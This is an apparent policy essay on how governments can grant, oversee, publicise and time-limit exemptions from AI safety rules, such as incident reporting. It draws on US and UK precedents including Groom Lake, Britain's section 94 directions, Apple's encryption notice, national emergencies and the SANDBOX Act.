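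A government that replaces a public rule with a private one makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether the substitute is adequate. The department had little reason to keep the orders secret, since it published them after NPR's report, as it told the broadcaster in response to a freedom of information request (NPR, 2026). By contrast, when the department wanted to change its formal worker safety regulations, the law required it to publish the proposal and invite comments, which it did in January, as Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026) reports.

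Department of Energy officials announced that four reactors had reached criticality by the July deadline, one more than the president had asked for. The programme was fast, but it is too early to tell whether it was safe enough. Serious reactor accidents are rare, so a few months without one would be likely even under weak rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* calls the programme a "massive experiment" in deregulating untested designs. The group has long campaigned for stricter nuclear safety, but its point about testing is fair because the designs are new.

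The department expanded the programme in August 2026 by adding 13 projects to a follow-on scheme, according to Patel's *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (2026). By law, the department may authorise reactors built under contract with it and for its own account, but not reactors that a utility runs to sell power (Orrick, *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing*, 2026).

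In October the NRC completed a rule that lets companies use analyses and test data from this work when they apply for commercial licences, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. Reusing the data is sensible, provided that the NRC makes its own assessment of it. An AI regulator could similarly accept military test results as evidence about a commercial model, but it should examine the results itself rather than rely on the military's approval.

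### Waivers in the US government's own AI rules

American agencies can also waive safeguards on AI they use themselves. The main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Agencies must take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The precautions include testing before use, a written assessment of likely effects and human oversight.

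An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a particular system only after assessing that system and finding in writing that the precaution would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must keep a central record of waivers, report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary with the reasons.

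This is a good model for developers' exemptions because each waiver covers one system and its existence is made public. Its weakness is that the chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, and promoting AI is part of the job. The public summary partly makes up for this, since outsiders can at least question a poor reason.

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. President Trump dealt with those on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The memorandum also contains a waiver, but it applies to a duty to end contracts with certain companies and does not directly affect AI safeguards.

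NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable a military AI system, or change it materially, without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency can make an exception for up to a year when it needs the company for national security, subject to "appropriate risk mitigation measures and enhanced oversight". The head of the agency must personally report the exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require the agency to publish the exception or tell Congress.

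The president ordered a separate policy on safeguards within 90 days. It was to match the rules for ordinary systems, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate", a phrase that leaves room to drop the public summaries. He also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That criticism is somewhat harsh, because the president also ordered rigorous testing and made commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. But those commitments are general, and an inspector would need the detailed policy to know which precautions an agency had skipped.

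None of these waivers excuses a developer from its own duties, such as sending incident reports to California. A government writing exemptions for developers could combine the better parts of both waiver systems by requiring a written finding about a single AI system, a report signed by the head of the agency, and a public summary. The summary need not name the developer or the operation. It could say that for the next year one company may send its incident reports to a cleared official instead of the state, because the reports would describe military work.

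## Overseeing an exemption the public cannot see

A government can usually publish more about a secret exemption than the fact that it exists. In April 2026 President Trump exempted some of the Air Force's fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from parts of the Clean Water Act. The White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force’s Jet Fighter Training Operations* bears his signature, names the law, lists two sections that still apply and gives an end date of 20 April 2027. People who live downstream can learn from it which law the president lifted and when to object, without it revealing to foreign spies how pilots train.

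An AI exemption could come with a similar notice. Five facts should nearly always be public.

| Public fact | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| An exemption exists | Ask a legislator or a court to look into it |
| Its legal basis | Check whether the law allows it |
| Who signed it | Question that person |
| Its end date | Object before anyone renews it |
| How many exemptions the government granted, refused and renewed that year | Notice when exemptions become routine |

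Sometimes even a notice that an exemption exists would reveal a secret. If only two companies make a certain kind of model, an enemy could infer from a notice published a week after an attack which of them is helping the army. In such cases, the government could omit the notice and count the exemption only in the yearly total. The Patent Office already publishes totals for its secrecy orders, which don't reveal the inventions. By contrast, the securities accounting exemption requires only a summary to the intelligence committees, so investors can't tell how often agencies use it.

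### The air base at Groom Lake

In the 1990s the US government would not confirm the name of its air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51. *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that former workers said the open burning of hazardous waste there had poisoned them. In 1994 Helen Frost, a worker's widow, and others sued the Air Force under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste. Stella Kasza and others sued the EPA for failing to inspect the base.

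The secretary of the Air Force claimed the state secrets privilege over ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". Her department argued that harmless-looking facts could reveal a secret when combined. For example, a list of chemicals might show what engineers were building. The Ninth Circuit accepted the claim in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) and ended Frost's case without a trial. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

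But the waste law still applied to the base. EPA staff inspected it between December 1994 and March 1995, after Kasza sued. The Air Force gave them an inventory of its waste, and Nevada officials with security clearances could read the inspection report. The EPA and the Air Force also signed an agreement on future compliance.

RCRA also required the EPA to publish these reports and made no exception for classified information. The trial judge ruled that only the president could lift that duty, and President Clinton did so on 29 September 1995. His exemption covered only rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, and left every other requirement in force (Federal Register, 1995).

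Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), an exemption lasts at most a year unless the president renews it, and every January the president must report the past year's exemptions to Congress. *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (Bush, 2003) gives the date and legal basis of the exemption President Bush had signed the previous September. The public can therefore follow the base's legal status even though it knows almost nothing else about the base.

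The arrangement helped later workers more than the people who sued. The trial judge found that Kasza's lawsuit had led to the inspection, but the plaintiffs never got a trial, and the public never saw what the inspectors found. The EPA was also less independent than it looked, because the same team of Justice Department lawyers represented both it and the Air Force.

The majority held that a department head could use the state secrets privilege in a waste case even without a presidential exemption. Judge Wallace Tashima agreed with the result but objected to this part of the reasoning. He pointed out that nobody has to renew the privilege or report its use to Congress, and warned of a "wide and invisible diffusion of power". The majority replied, correctly, that the privilege only keeps evidence out of court and doesn't excuse a base from the rules. But citizens can't enforce a rule if they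 can't use the evidence. A legislature that writes an AI exemption could close this gap by stating that officials may withhold the reports it covers only by invoking that exemption.

### Four kinds of overseer

The EPA's inspectors at Groom Lake were cleared reviewers, experts who check compliance and are allowed to see secrets. A government can also use legislative committees, judges, and inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within.

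| Overseer | Access | Independence | Power to stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewer in the regulator | The developer's site and files, if the exemption requires the developer to open them | Outside the customer agency, but the executive can withdraw the clearance | Can enforce the rules that remain and recommend ending the exemption |
| Inspector general | Nearly everything inside the agency, and many contractors' records | Separate from the agency's managers, but the president can dismiss most of them | None, only reports and recommendations |
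| Legislative committee | What the executive discloses, plus whatever the committee can force out of it | Outside the executive, though members may protect a president of their own party | Can cut off money or change the law, usually slowly |
| Judge with cleared opposing counsel | The evidence that the government and other parties file | Strong | Can order the activity to stop, but only once a case arrives |

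A judge who hears only the government may miss the flaws in its argument, so some courts appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue the other side. The US court that approves intelligence surveillance has had a formal system for this since 2015. The lawyer can read the secret evidence but can't freely discuss it with the people affected. For example, if a secret report wrongly described a filter as working, the lawyer couldn't ask the worker who cleaned it whether that was true.

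Routine checks need someone who understands the rule, so a reviewer with a security clearance could visit the AI developer every few months. The legislative committee would receive every exemption in full. If the reviewer wanted to end an exemption and the agency buying the AI objected, a judge could hear both sides in secret.

### The American watchdogs in late 2026

Several of the US bodies that might oversee such an exemption have lost independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

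Trump also dismissed three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. A judge found two of the dismissals illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The dispute was still in court in November 2026, when James warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) that it could affect other agencies.

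Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. By April 2026 it had one, a former official from Trump's first administration. It still published a staff report supporting a contested surveillance power, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson said rules from October 2024, when the board had enough members, allowed such reports. The report's conclusions may be right, but they would be more credible if members from both parties had examined them.

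If Congress creates a new AI watchdog to oversee these exemptions, it may not be able to stop the president from firing the watchdog's members. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) describes the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as ending such protection for independent agencies. That makes congressional committees and courts more important, because the president can't fire their members.

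The public may still not learn what a court finds in secret. A 2015 law requires the government to review the surveillance court's significant opinions and release as much of them as it can. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal an opinion that criticised it. He works for a civil liberties group, but Congress could check his accusation by asking for the opinion and the date of its review.

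### Britain's secret directions to telephone companies

Section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister direct a telephone company to do almost anything in the interests of national security or relations with another country. The minister had to consult the company first, but no judge had to approve. Ministers were supposed to show each direction to Parliament unless they thought disclosure would do harm, and the company could not disclose a secret direction.

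From 2001, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, regularly used these directions to collect phone and internet records in bulk. MI5, the domestic security service, did the same from 2005. The records covered huge numbers of people who were not suspected of anything. Hardly any members of Parliament knew of the practice, so few could have asked about it. The campaign group Privacy International later challenged it in the EU's Court of Justice.

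Privacy International sued in Britain in June 2015, at first over other large sets of personal data that the agencies held, and added section 94 to its case in September. That November, when the government published a bill to replace the old power, it publicly admitted that the agencies had been collecting phone records.

The New Law Journal's *Human rights* (2016) reports on an October 2016 ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. The tribunal found the directions lawful under domestic law. But it also found that the collection had breached the European right to privacy until the government acknowledged it in 2015, because oversight had been inadequate and the public could not have known the rules.

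The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2018) held that foreign secretaries had unlawfully left GCHQ to choose which data some companies must hand over. The delegation had gone on for more than a decade, although a judge reading one of the directions in 2001 might have spotted it immediately. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the tribunal applied the EU court's 2020 ruling on bulk records and found that the scheme had also broken EU law.

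Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister still decides whether a notice or warrant is necessary, but a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, now normally has to approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency, a minister can issue some warrants without prior approval, but they lapse unless a commissioner approves them within three working days. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies and publishes yearly totals.

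The commissioner sees the papers without anyone having to sue, which solves the main problem with section 94. But the commissioner normally hears only the government's case, and reviews the minister's decision rather than making a fresh one. An AI exemption could use the same two-stage approval, with a security-cleared lawyer to oppose the longest or broadest requests.

### Apple's challenge

Britain's new system still allows a great deal of secrecy. Under the 2016 act, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to remain able to hand over data when served with a warrant. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

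In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice. Apple offers users of iCloud, its online storage service, an optional form of encryption to which only they hold the keys. It withdrew the option in Britain and challenged the notice before the tribunal.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible, wanted to hide even the "bare details of the case", including who had brought it. The tribunal refused in April 2025 and published Apple's name. Keenan and Basri (2026) write in *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* that the government later seems to have withdrawn or changed the notice under American pressure. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government would still neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed.

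On 17 September, the tribunal heard part of the argument in public and part without the campaign groups that had brought their own claim. For the most secret part, Apple had to leave as well. Jason Beer, a barrister working for the tribunal, argued on behalf of whoever was excluded.

The government had a serious argument for staying silent. Keenan and Basri explain that if it denied false reports but refused to comment on true ones, people would soon learn that a refusal meant the report was true. It therefore has to give the same answer whether or not a report is true.

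On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that Apple has a notice. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) describes how the judges tested the security claim. The government said it had investigated newspaper reports that cited its officials and had not found the source, but it gave no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done damage.

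According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press. It had also let Apple brief members of the US administration. Anyone interested in the subject already knew about the notice, so confirming its existence would reveal nothing new.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hold the trial in the first half of 2027, and Keenan and Basri expect crucial parts to be private. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) points out that the details of the notice remain secret and that the government could still withdraw or settle. A government spokesperson told Martin that the powers have strict safeguards and that these decisions should rest with elected governments and judges,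 "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

When an agency claims that publishing a fact would do harm, an official can ask, as the judges did, what harm followed the last time someone published a similar fact. But Apple fought the secrecy. A developer with a new exemption would rarely do that, so the basic facts about an exemption should become public automatically.

### Reporting wrongdoing in classified work

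An overseer can't ask about a problem that managers have hidden, so it relies on employees to report it. For example, an engineer might find that someone has altered a secret model's safety tests.

For an "urgent concern" about intelligence work, such as a serious breach of law, the US process has four steps:

1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general through a secure channel.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
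3. If it does, the complaint goes to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If it does not, the employee may still approach the committees, after notifying the agency head and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

The law also forbids managers from punishing the employee. Someone who suspects retaliation can complain to an inspector general and may later ask for a review by an outside panel of inspectors general. The public version of the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) covers panel requests and urgent-concern complaints.

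A recent complaint took far longer to reach Congress than these deadlines suggest. An intelligence employee filed the one-page complaint in mid-April 2025, according to a chronology from the employee's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026). It alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime for the same reason. The complaint concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Leading members of Congress did not review it until early 2026.

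The acting inspector general, a career official, concluded in June 2025 that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she couldn't assess the second. Her office closed the matter that month, CBS News reports. Her successor, Christopher Fox, told lawmakers that he would not have considered the complaint urgent. Newsday reports that it would then never have reached them. According to KRDO, Fox also called the underlying intelligence the "most sensitive to date" in any such complaint. That could explain some care in handling it, but hardly a nine-month delay.

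Fox had recently worked for Gabbard. Another Gabbard adviser had moved into the inspector general's office in May 2025, about two weeks after the employee reportedly first contacted its hotline. Greenblatt, in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, calls such appointments "deeply problematic", though he has a grievance against the administration because Trump dismissed him as an inspector general. The evidence shows that an employee could not rely much on the office's independence. It doesn't show that anyone suppressed a valid complaint, since a career official made the first decision.

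The government also controls who has the security clearance needed to help whistleblowers with classified information. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who often represents intelligence whistleblowers, though a judge blocked the revocation that December.

A law on AI exemptions could let employees take complaints straight to cleared staff on a legislative committee, without needing instructions from the agency they are complaining about. It could also require that a complaint go to the committee automatically if the inspector general misses a deadline. Committees would receive more weak complaints, but their staff could discard most of those quickly.

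### Whether more readers mean more leaks

Security agencies reasonably worry about letting more people read secrets. Each new reader might talk to a journalist, lose a document or work for a foreign government. Overseers also have their own motives for leaking. A legislator, for example, may want to embarrass the president.

The best-known leaks have come from people inside secret programmes. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, was a contractor. Jack Teixeira, who posted military documents online in 2022 and 2023, worked on computer systems for the Air National Guard. In the Apple case, the tribunal concluded that the government itself had authorised some of the briefings.

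The small number of leaks from oversight bodies doesn't prove that overseers are unusually trustworthy. There are so few overseers that they would account for few leaks even if they were as careless as everyone else. And in 2018 the former security director of the Senate Intelligence Committee pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with a reporter, though prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

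Having few reviewers limits the added risk of a leak. If 500 people at a developer and its customer agency already know a secret, five cleared reviewers increase the total by 1%. Storing the documents on an extra computer system could add more risk than the five people, since a hacker needs to break into only one system. Reviewers can avoid this by reading documents where they are already stored and leaving their notes there, while the developer logs each visit. If only a dozen people know about an operation, five reviewers would be a much larger increase, and one may be enough.

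### Getting confidential reports to the states

State regulators need a secure way to receive reports that are sensitive but not classified. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have, so states wouldn't each have to build a new system. The idea suits New York, which put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services. Bank examiners are also used to handling information that could cause serious harm if it leaked.

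A platform designed for financial records may not be secure enough to hold a description of how to break into a power station. The states could use it only for short notices and leave the technical details at the developers' offices. Before using it, they should have outside specialists try to break into it, and limit access to each report to the officials who need it.

Classified reports can't go on such a platform. But Nevada's part in the Groom Lake inspection shows that state officials can get clearances and check compliance at a secret federal site. Many states also have fusion centres, which share threat information with the federal government. Some state staff at these centres already hold clearances. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 incident reports, helps run one of the centres.

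California could also seek clearances for two or three of its AI staff. They would read a classified report in a secure federal or state room, then tell their colleagues in an unclassified note whether the developer had met its deadline and whether the state needed to act. The federal government would still control the clearances and might refuse them during a dispute with the state. An exemption that depends on state review should therefore lapse if the federal government leaves the state with nobody cleared to do that review.

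## Setting an end date and deciding on renewal

An exemption can end on a fixed date, after an event such as the loss of a cleared reviewer, or when an official revokes it because the developer has broken its terms. Most exemptions need at least two of these endings, and whichever comes first should apply.

### Dates, events and breaches

A sunset clause ends an exemption or a law on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so nobody has to remember to end it. It suits an exemption that a developer needs for a known period, such as the weeks before testers can examine a model that an army is already using.

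If the reason for an exemption could disappear at any time, it is better to end the exemption when that happens than on a fixed date. If a developer withholds a report because other companies haven't fixed a software flaw, the secrecy should end when they fix the flaw or someone else publishes it. Similarly, an exemption tied to a contract should end if the contract ends early. But somebody has to notice the event. The Rocky Flats incinerator kept its exemption for years after the reason for it had gone. The developer should therefore have to report the event within a few days, and the exemption should also have an end date in case the developer fails to report.

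Governments can suitably use revocation for breach with any exemption that has conditions. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) relies on it almost entirely. The amendment would exempt AI companies from competition law when they share information about serious AI risks, or when they notify the government and then agree to delay a model. It sets no end date, but a company loses the protection if federal officials determine that it is acting in bad faith, and the officials can ask a court to stop the company.

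Revocation works only if officials are willing to use it, and an agency that depends on the developer's model will hesitate. There is also a risk of misuse, since an administration that dislikes the developer may look for a breach. Before revoking an exemption, an official should have to identify the broken condition in writing and give the developer a short time to answer. If people are in danger, the official can suspend the exemption before taking these steps.

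The right ending depends on what the developer asked for.

| Request | Ending that fits best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release from a duty | A fixed date | The developer must allow testing within 60 days of delivery |
| Secrecy | An event, with a date in reserve | Other companies fix the flaw, or six months pass |
| Immunity from lawsuits | A fixed date for new work, and revocation for breach | Work that met the terms before that date stays protected |
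| Displacement of one government's rules by another's | A fixed date that only the legislature can extend | State laws apply again after three years |
| Transfer to another supervisor | An event | The new supervisor no longer has the staff to do the checks |

### How long a renewable exemption lasts

An end date does little if renewal is easy. Suppose each term of an exemption lasts T years, and the government renews it with the same probability p every time. Let L be the average number of years the exemption lasts. It lasts for its full first term, and if it is then renewed, it has an average of L years left, just as it did at the start. So L = T + pL, which gives L = T/(1 − p).

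| Length of each term | Chance of renewal | Average life | Chance that it lasts beyond ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | 20 years | 59% |
| 2 years | 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 1 year | 95% | 20 years | 60% |

The first two exemptions have the same term, but one lasts five times as long as the other. The third has half the term of the first but lasts just as long. More frequent reviews could cause this, because officials who must decide twice as often may look less carefully each time. A legislature that wants short exemptions may therefore gain more from a demanding renewal procedure than from a shorter term.

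The formula assumes that the chance of renewal stays constant, but it could fall as evidence against an exemption accumulates, or rise as the developer and its customer get used to having it. The chance also varies between exemptions, which makes their average life longer than the formula gives for the average chance. If half of all one-year exemptions have a 95% chance of renewal and the other half have a 50% chance, the average life is 11 years. The formula gives less than four years for the average chance of 72.5%.

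### National emergencies

Renewal rates can be very high. US agencies have to renew patent secrecy orders every year, and in fiscal 2024 the government lifted 40 of more than 6,000. At that rate an order would last about 150 years on average.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency also ends on its anniversary unless the president notifies Congress and publishes a notice that it will continue. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents of both parties renewed it every year for at least 45 years. If each renewal had been only 90% likely, the chance of 45 in a row would have been less than 1%.

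The national emergency over Iran is the oldest still in effect, so it is not typical. President Obama ended the one over Liberia in 2015, after 11 years. The repeated renewals over Iran also don't prove that presidents were careless, since the United States and Iran remained hostile and went to war in 2026.

But the procedure gives a president little reason to end an emergency. The president both uses the powers and decides whether to renew them, and renewal takes only a short notice. The act also requires each house of Congress to consider ending every emergency at six-month intervals, but Congress has mostly ignored this requirement. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution.

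### The Campbell coal plant

The US energy secretary has repeatedly used 90-day emergency orders to keep old power plants running. These orders compel a company to act instead of excusing it from a rule, but the secretary must likewise decide whether to renew each one. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* lists those issued since May 2025 and identifies the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan as the longest-running case of delayed retirement.

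The plant's main owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to close it on 31 May 2025. That month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available, and he has renewed the order six times. The latest order runs until 12 February 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). The seven 90-day orders add up to about 21 months.

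The risk that justified the first order has since fallen. That order relied on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, that the region faced an elevated risk of shortages in summer 2025. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) points out that NERC lowered the risk to "normal" for summer 2026. NERC did not count Campbell among the region's expected resources in that assessment, so the emergency orders cannot explain the improvement.

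By August 2026 the government was describing a much longer-term problem. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, the sixth in the series, cites a NERC warning that the region is at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years, as data centres multiply and older plants close. It also quotes a presidential memorandum that calls reliable coal power essential to national defence. In a footnote, the department argues that a closed coal plant is hard to reopen, and that Campbell therefore has to keep running for as long as the secretary finds a shortage likely to persist.

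Some of this is persuasive. The grid operator did declare emergency alerts during a winter storm in January 2026, and nobody can restart a demolished plant in a cold spell. But a five-year shortage gives regulators and power companies time to plan, which they normally lack in an emergency. If the order can continue until the shortage ends, the 90-day limit only determines how often the secretary must renew it.

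A federal appeals court ruled unanimously against the original order in September 2026 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*), more than a year after the order had ended. The judges wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

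Wright issued the seventh order on 13 November anyway. The department disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full court to rehear the case. As of 16 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it, according to *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026). Environmental groups told Daly there was no evidence the plant had ever been needed to prevent a blackout.

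The costs are also disputed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) presents the order as a way to reduce energy costs. Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). If a government required an independent report before each renewal, it would have at least one set of figures that neither side had produced.

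An AI exemption could follow the same course. A developer might first ask for three months' relief from testing because of a particular military operation, then ask for another three because China remains a threat. The official should treat the second request as a new claim and ask for new evidence. The law could also forbid renewal on grounds that a court has already rejected, unless a higher court suspends or reverses the ruling. Otherwise, officials could keep granting short exemptions that each expire before a court can rule on them.

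### A useful law that keeps expiring

Sunset clauses can also end protections that nearly everyone wants to keep. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn the government and each other about cyberattacks by protecting those that do so under the act from some lawsuits, including competition cases. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* adds that the shared information is exempt from public records requests and that the act limits the loss of legal privilege.

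Congress gave the protections a ten-year life so that it could revisit them. It then missed the deadline during a government shutdown.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The protections expire |
| 12 November 2025 | A funding law revives them until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | They expire again |
| 3 February 2026 | Another funding law revives them until 30 September |
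| September 2026 | A stopgap funding measure moves the end date to 11 December |

The February law also covered the period since the first expiry, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. That helped companies that had risked sharing information in October, but a cautious company's lawyers could not have known then that Congress would do this.

The delay has had little to do with how well the law works. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long renewal has support from both parties, and that a House committee backed one unanimously. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants to add an amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The end date let him hold up the law over a separate issue. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has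 accused him of confusing the law with a federal agency that shares its initials.

The damage seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that companies don't know whether they can rely on the law for long-term plans.

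Business groups are trying to attach a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defence bill, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to update the law for AI. For example, he wants the law to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A medium-term renewal is better than another extension of a few months, which gives companies little certainty and lawmakers little time.

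Whether an exemption can safely expire by default depends on what happens when it ends. A developer that loses an exemption from incident reporting has to report incidents again, which is usually good for the public, but companies may stop warning each other about attacks if they lose legal protection for doing so. A legislature could give such protections longer terms and start the review a year before the end date. It should also keep the protection for anything a company shared while the law was in force.

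### The House draft on state AI laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would preempt state laws on developing AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this could displace the three state frontier laws, including SB 53, while leaving in place generally applicable state laws and rules for deployed products.

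The preemption would end after three years unless Congress reauthorised it. This is stricter than renewal by a president's signature, because both chambers have to agree and the preemption ends if they miss the deadline. What happened to the 2015 law suggests that even a popular renewal may not pass in time. It also shows that Congress can put an extension into a funding bill that members feel they have to pass, so the preemption could continue with little debate about whether it worked.

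The larger problem is that if California could no longer require incident reports, Congress would by then have three fewer years of reports to show what the state law achieved. The draft provides for private audits of developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and these audits could supply some of the missing evidence. Congress could ask an independent body to compare them with publicly known incidents and publish its findings six months before the end date.

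States would also need to know what happens on the day preemption ends. If SB 53 applies again immediately, developers need time to prepare. If California has to pass it again, the displacement could last much longer than three years. The federal law should settle this in advance. It should also say that a state can't punish a developer for having ignored the rule while it was displaced, because that would be unfair.

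The sponsors have since moved on to the FRONTIER Act. Under the floor preemption that Trahan outlined in November, states could keep their stricter laws in the meantime, so the end date would matter less. Congress had not preempted the state frontier laws by the start of December.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies apply for waivers of federal rules to test AI products or offer them temporarily. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the programme. The waivers would not excuse a developer from SB 53. The bill was still a proposal in the February 2026 copy summarised in *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

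Under the SANDBOX Act, a waiver would last two years and the government could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*. Applicants would have to explain the project's benefits, its foreseeable risks and how they would reduce those risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. Those granted a waiver would have to disclose it publicly and report harm to regulators within 72 hours. These are good conditions, and the harm reports would be useful evidence at renewal.

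The ten-year limit matters most if renewal is nearly automatic. With a 90% chance of renewal, the limit cuts the average life of a two-year waiver from 20 years to about eight. With a 50% chance, it cuts the average only from 4 years to 3.9, because few waivers would last more than ten years without it.

The bill makes an initial waiver fairly easy to get. An agency would have 90 days to decide on an application, with one 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, OSTP would have to presume it had no objection. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* quotes an advocacy group's complaint that OSTP's director could also overrule an agency that refused. Cruz replies that a sandbox "is not a free pass".

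Deadlines protect companies from agencies that never answer. But a busy agency's silence is weak evidence that a product is safe, and it would be even weaker at renewal, when the agency could review what had happened. Congress should allow each renewal only if the agency explicitly approves it and gives reasons, even if Congress keeps the presumption for the first two years.

### A procedure for renewal

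A government can lower the chance of automatic renewal by requiring the following steps:

1. The developer makes a fresh application at least 90 days before the end date. It has to prove its case again, and cannot rely on having had an exemption before.
2. It provides evidence from the term that is ending. This should show how often it used the exemption, what compliance would have delayed or revealed each time, what went wrong, and whether the substitute safeguards worked.
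3. A cleared reviewer from outside the developer and the customer agency reports on that evidence, and on whether a less restrictive alternative has become available.
4. A higher authority approves each renewal. The regulator might grant the first term, the head of government the second, and the legislature any further time.
5. The law sets a maximum total, such as three years.
6. The developer keeps a plan for returning to compliance, with a date, a cost and the name of the person responsible.

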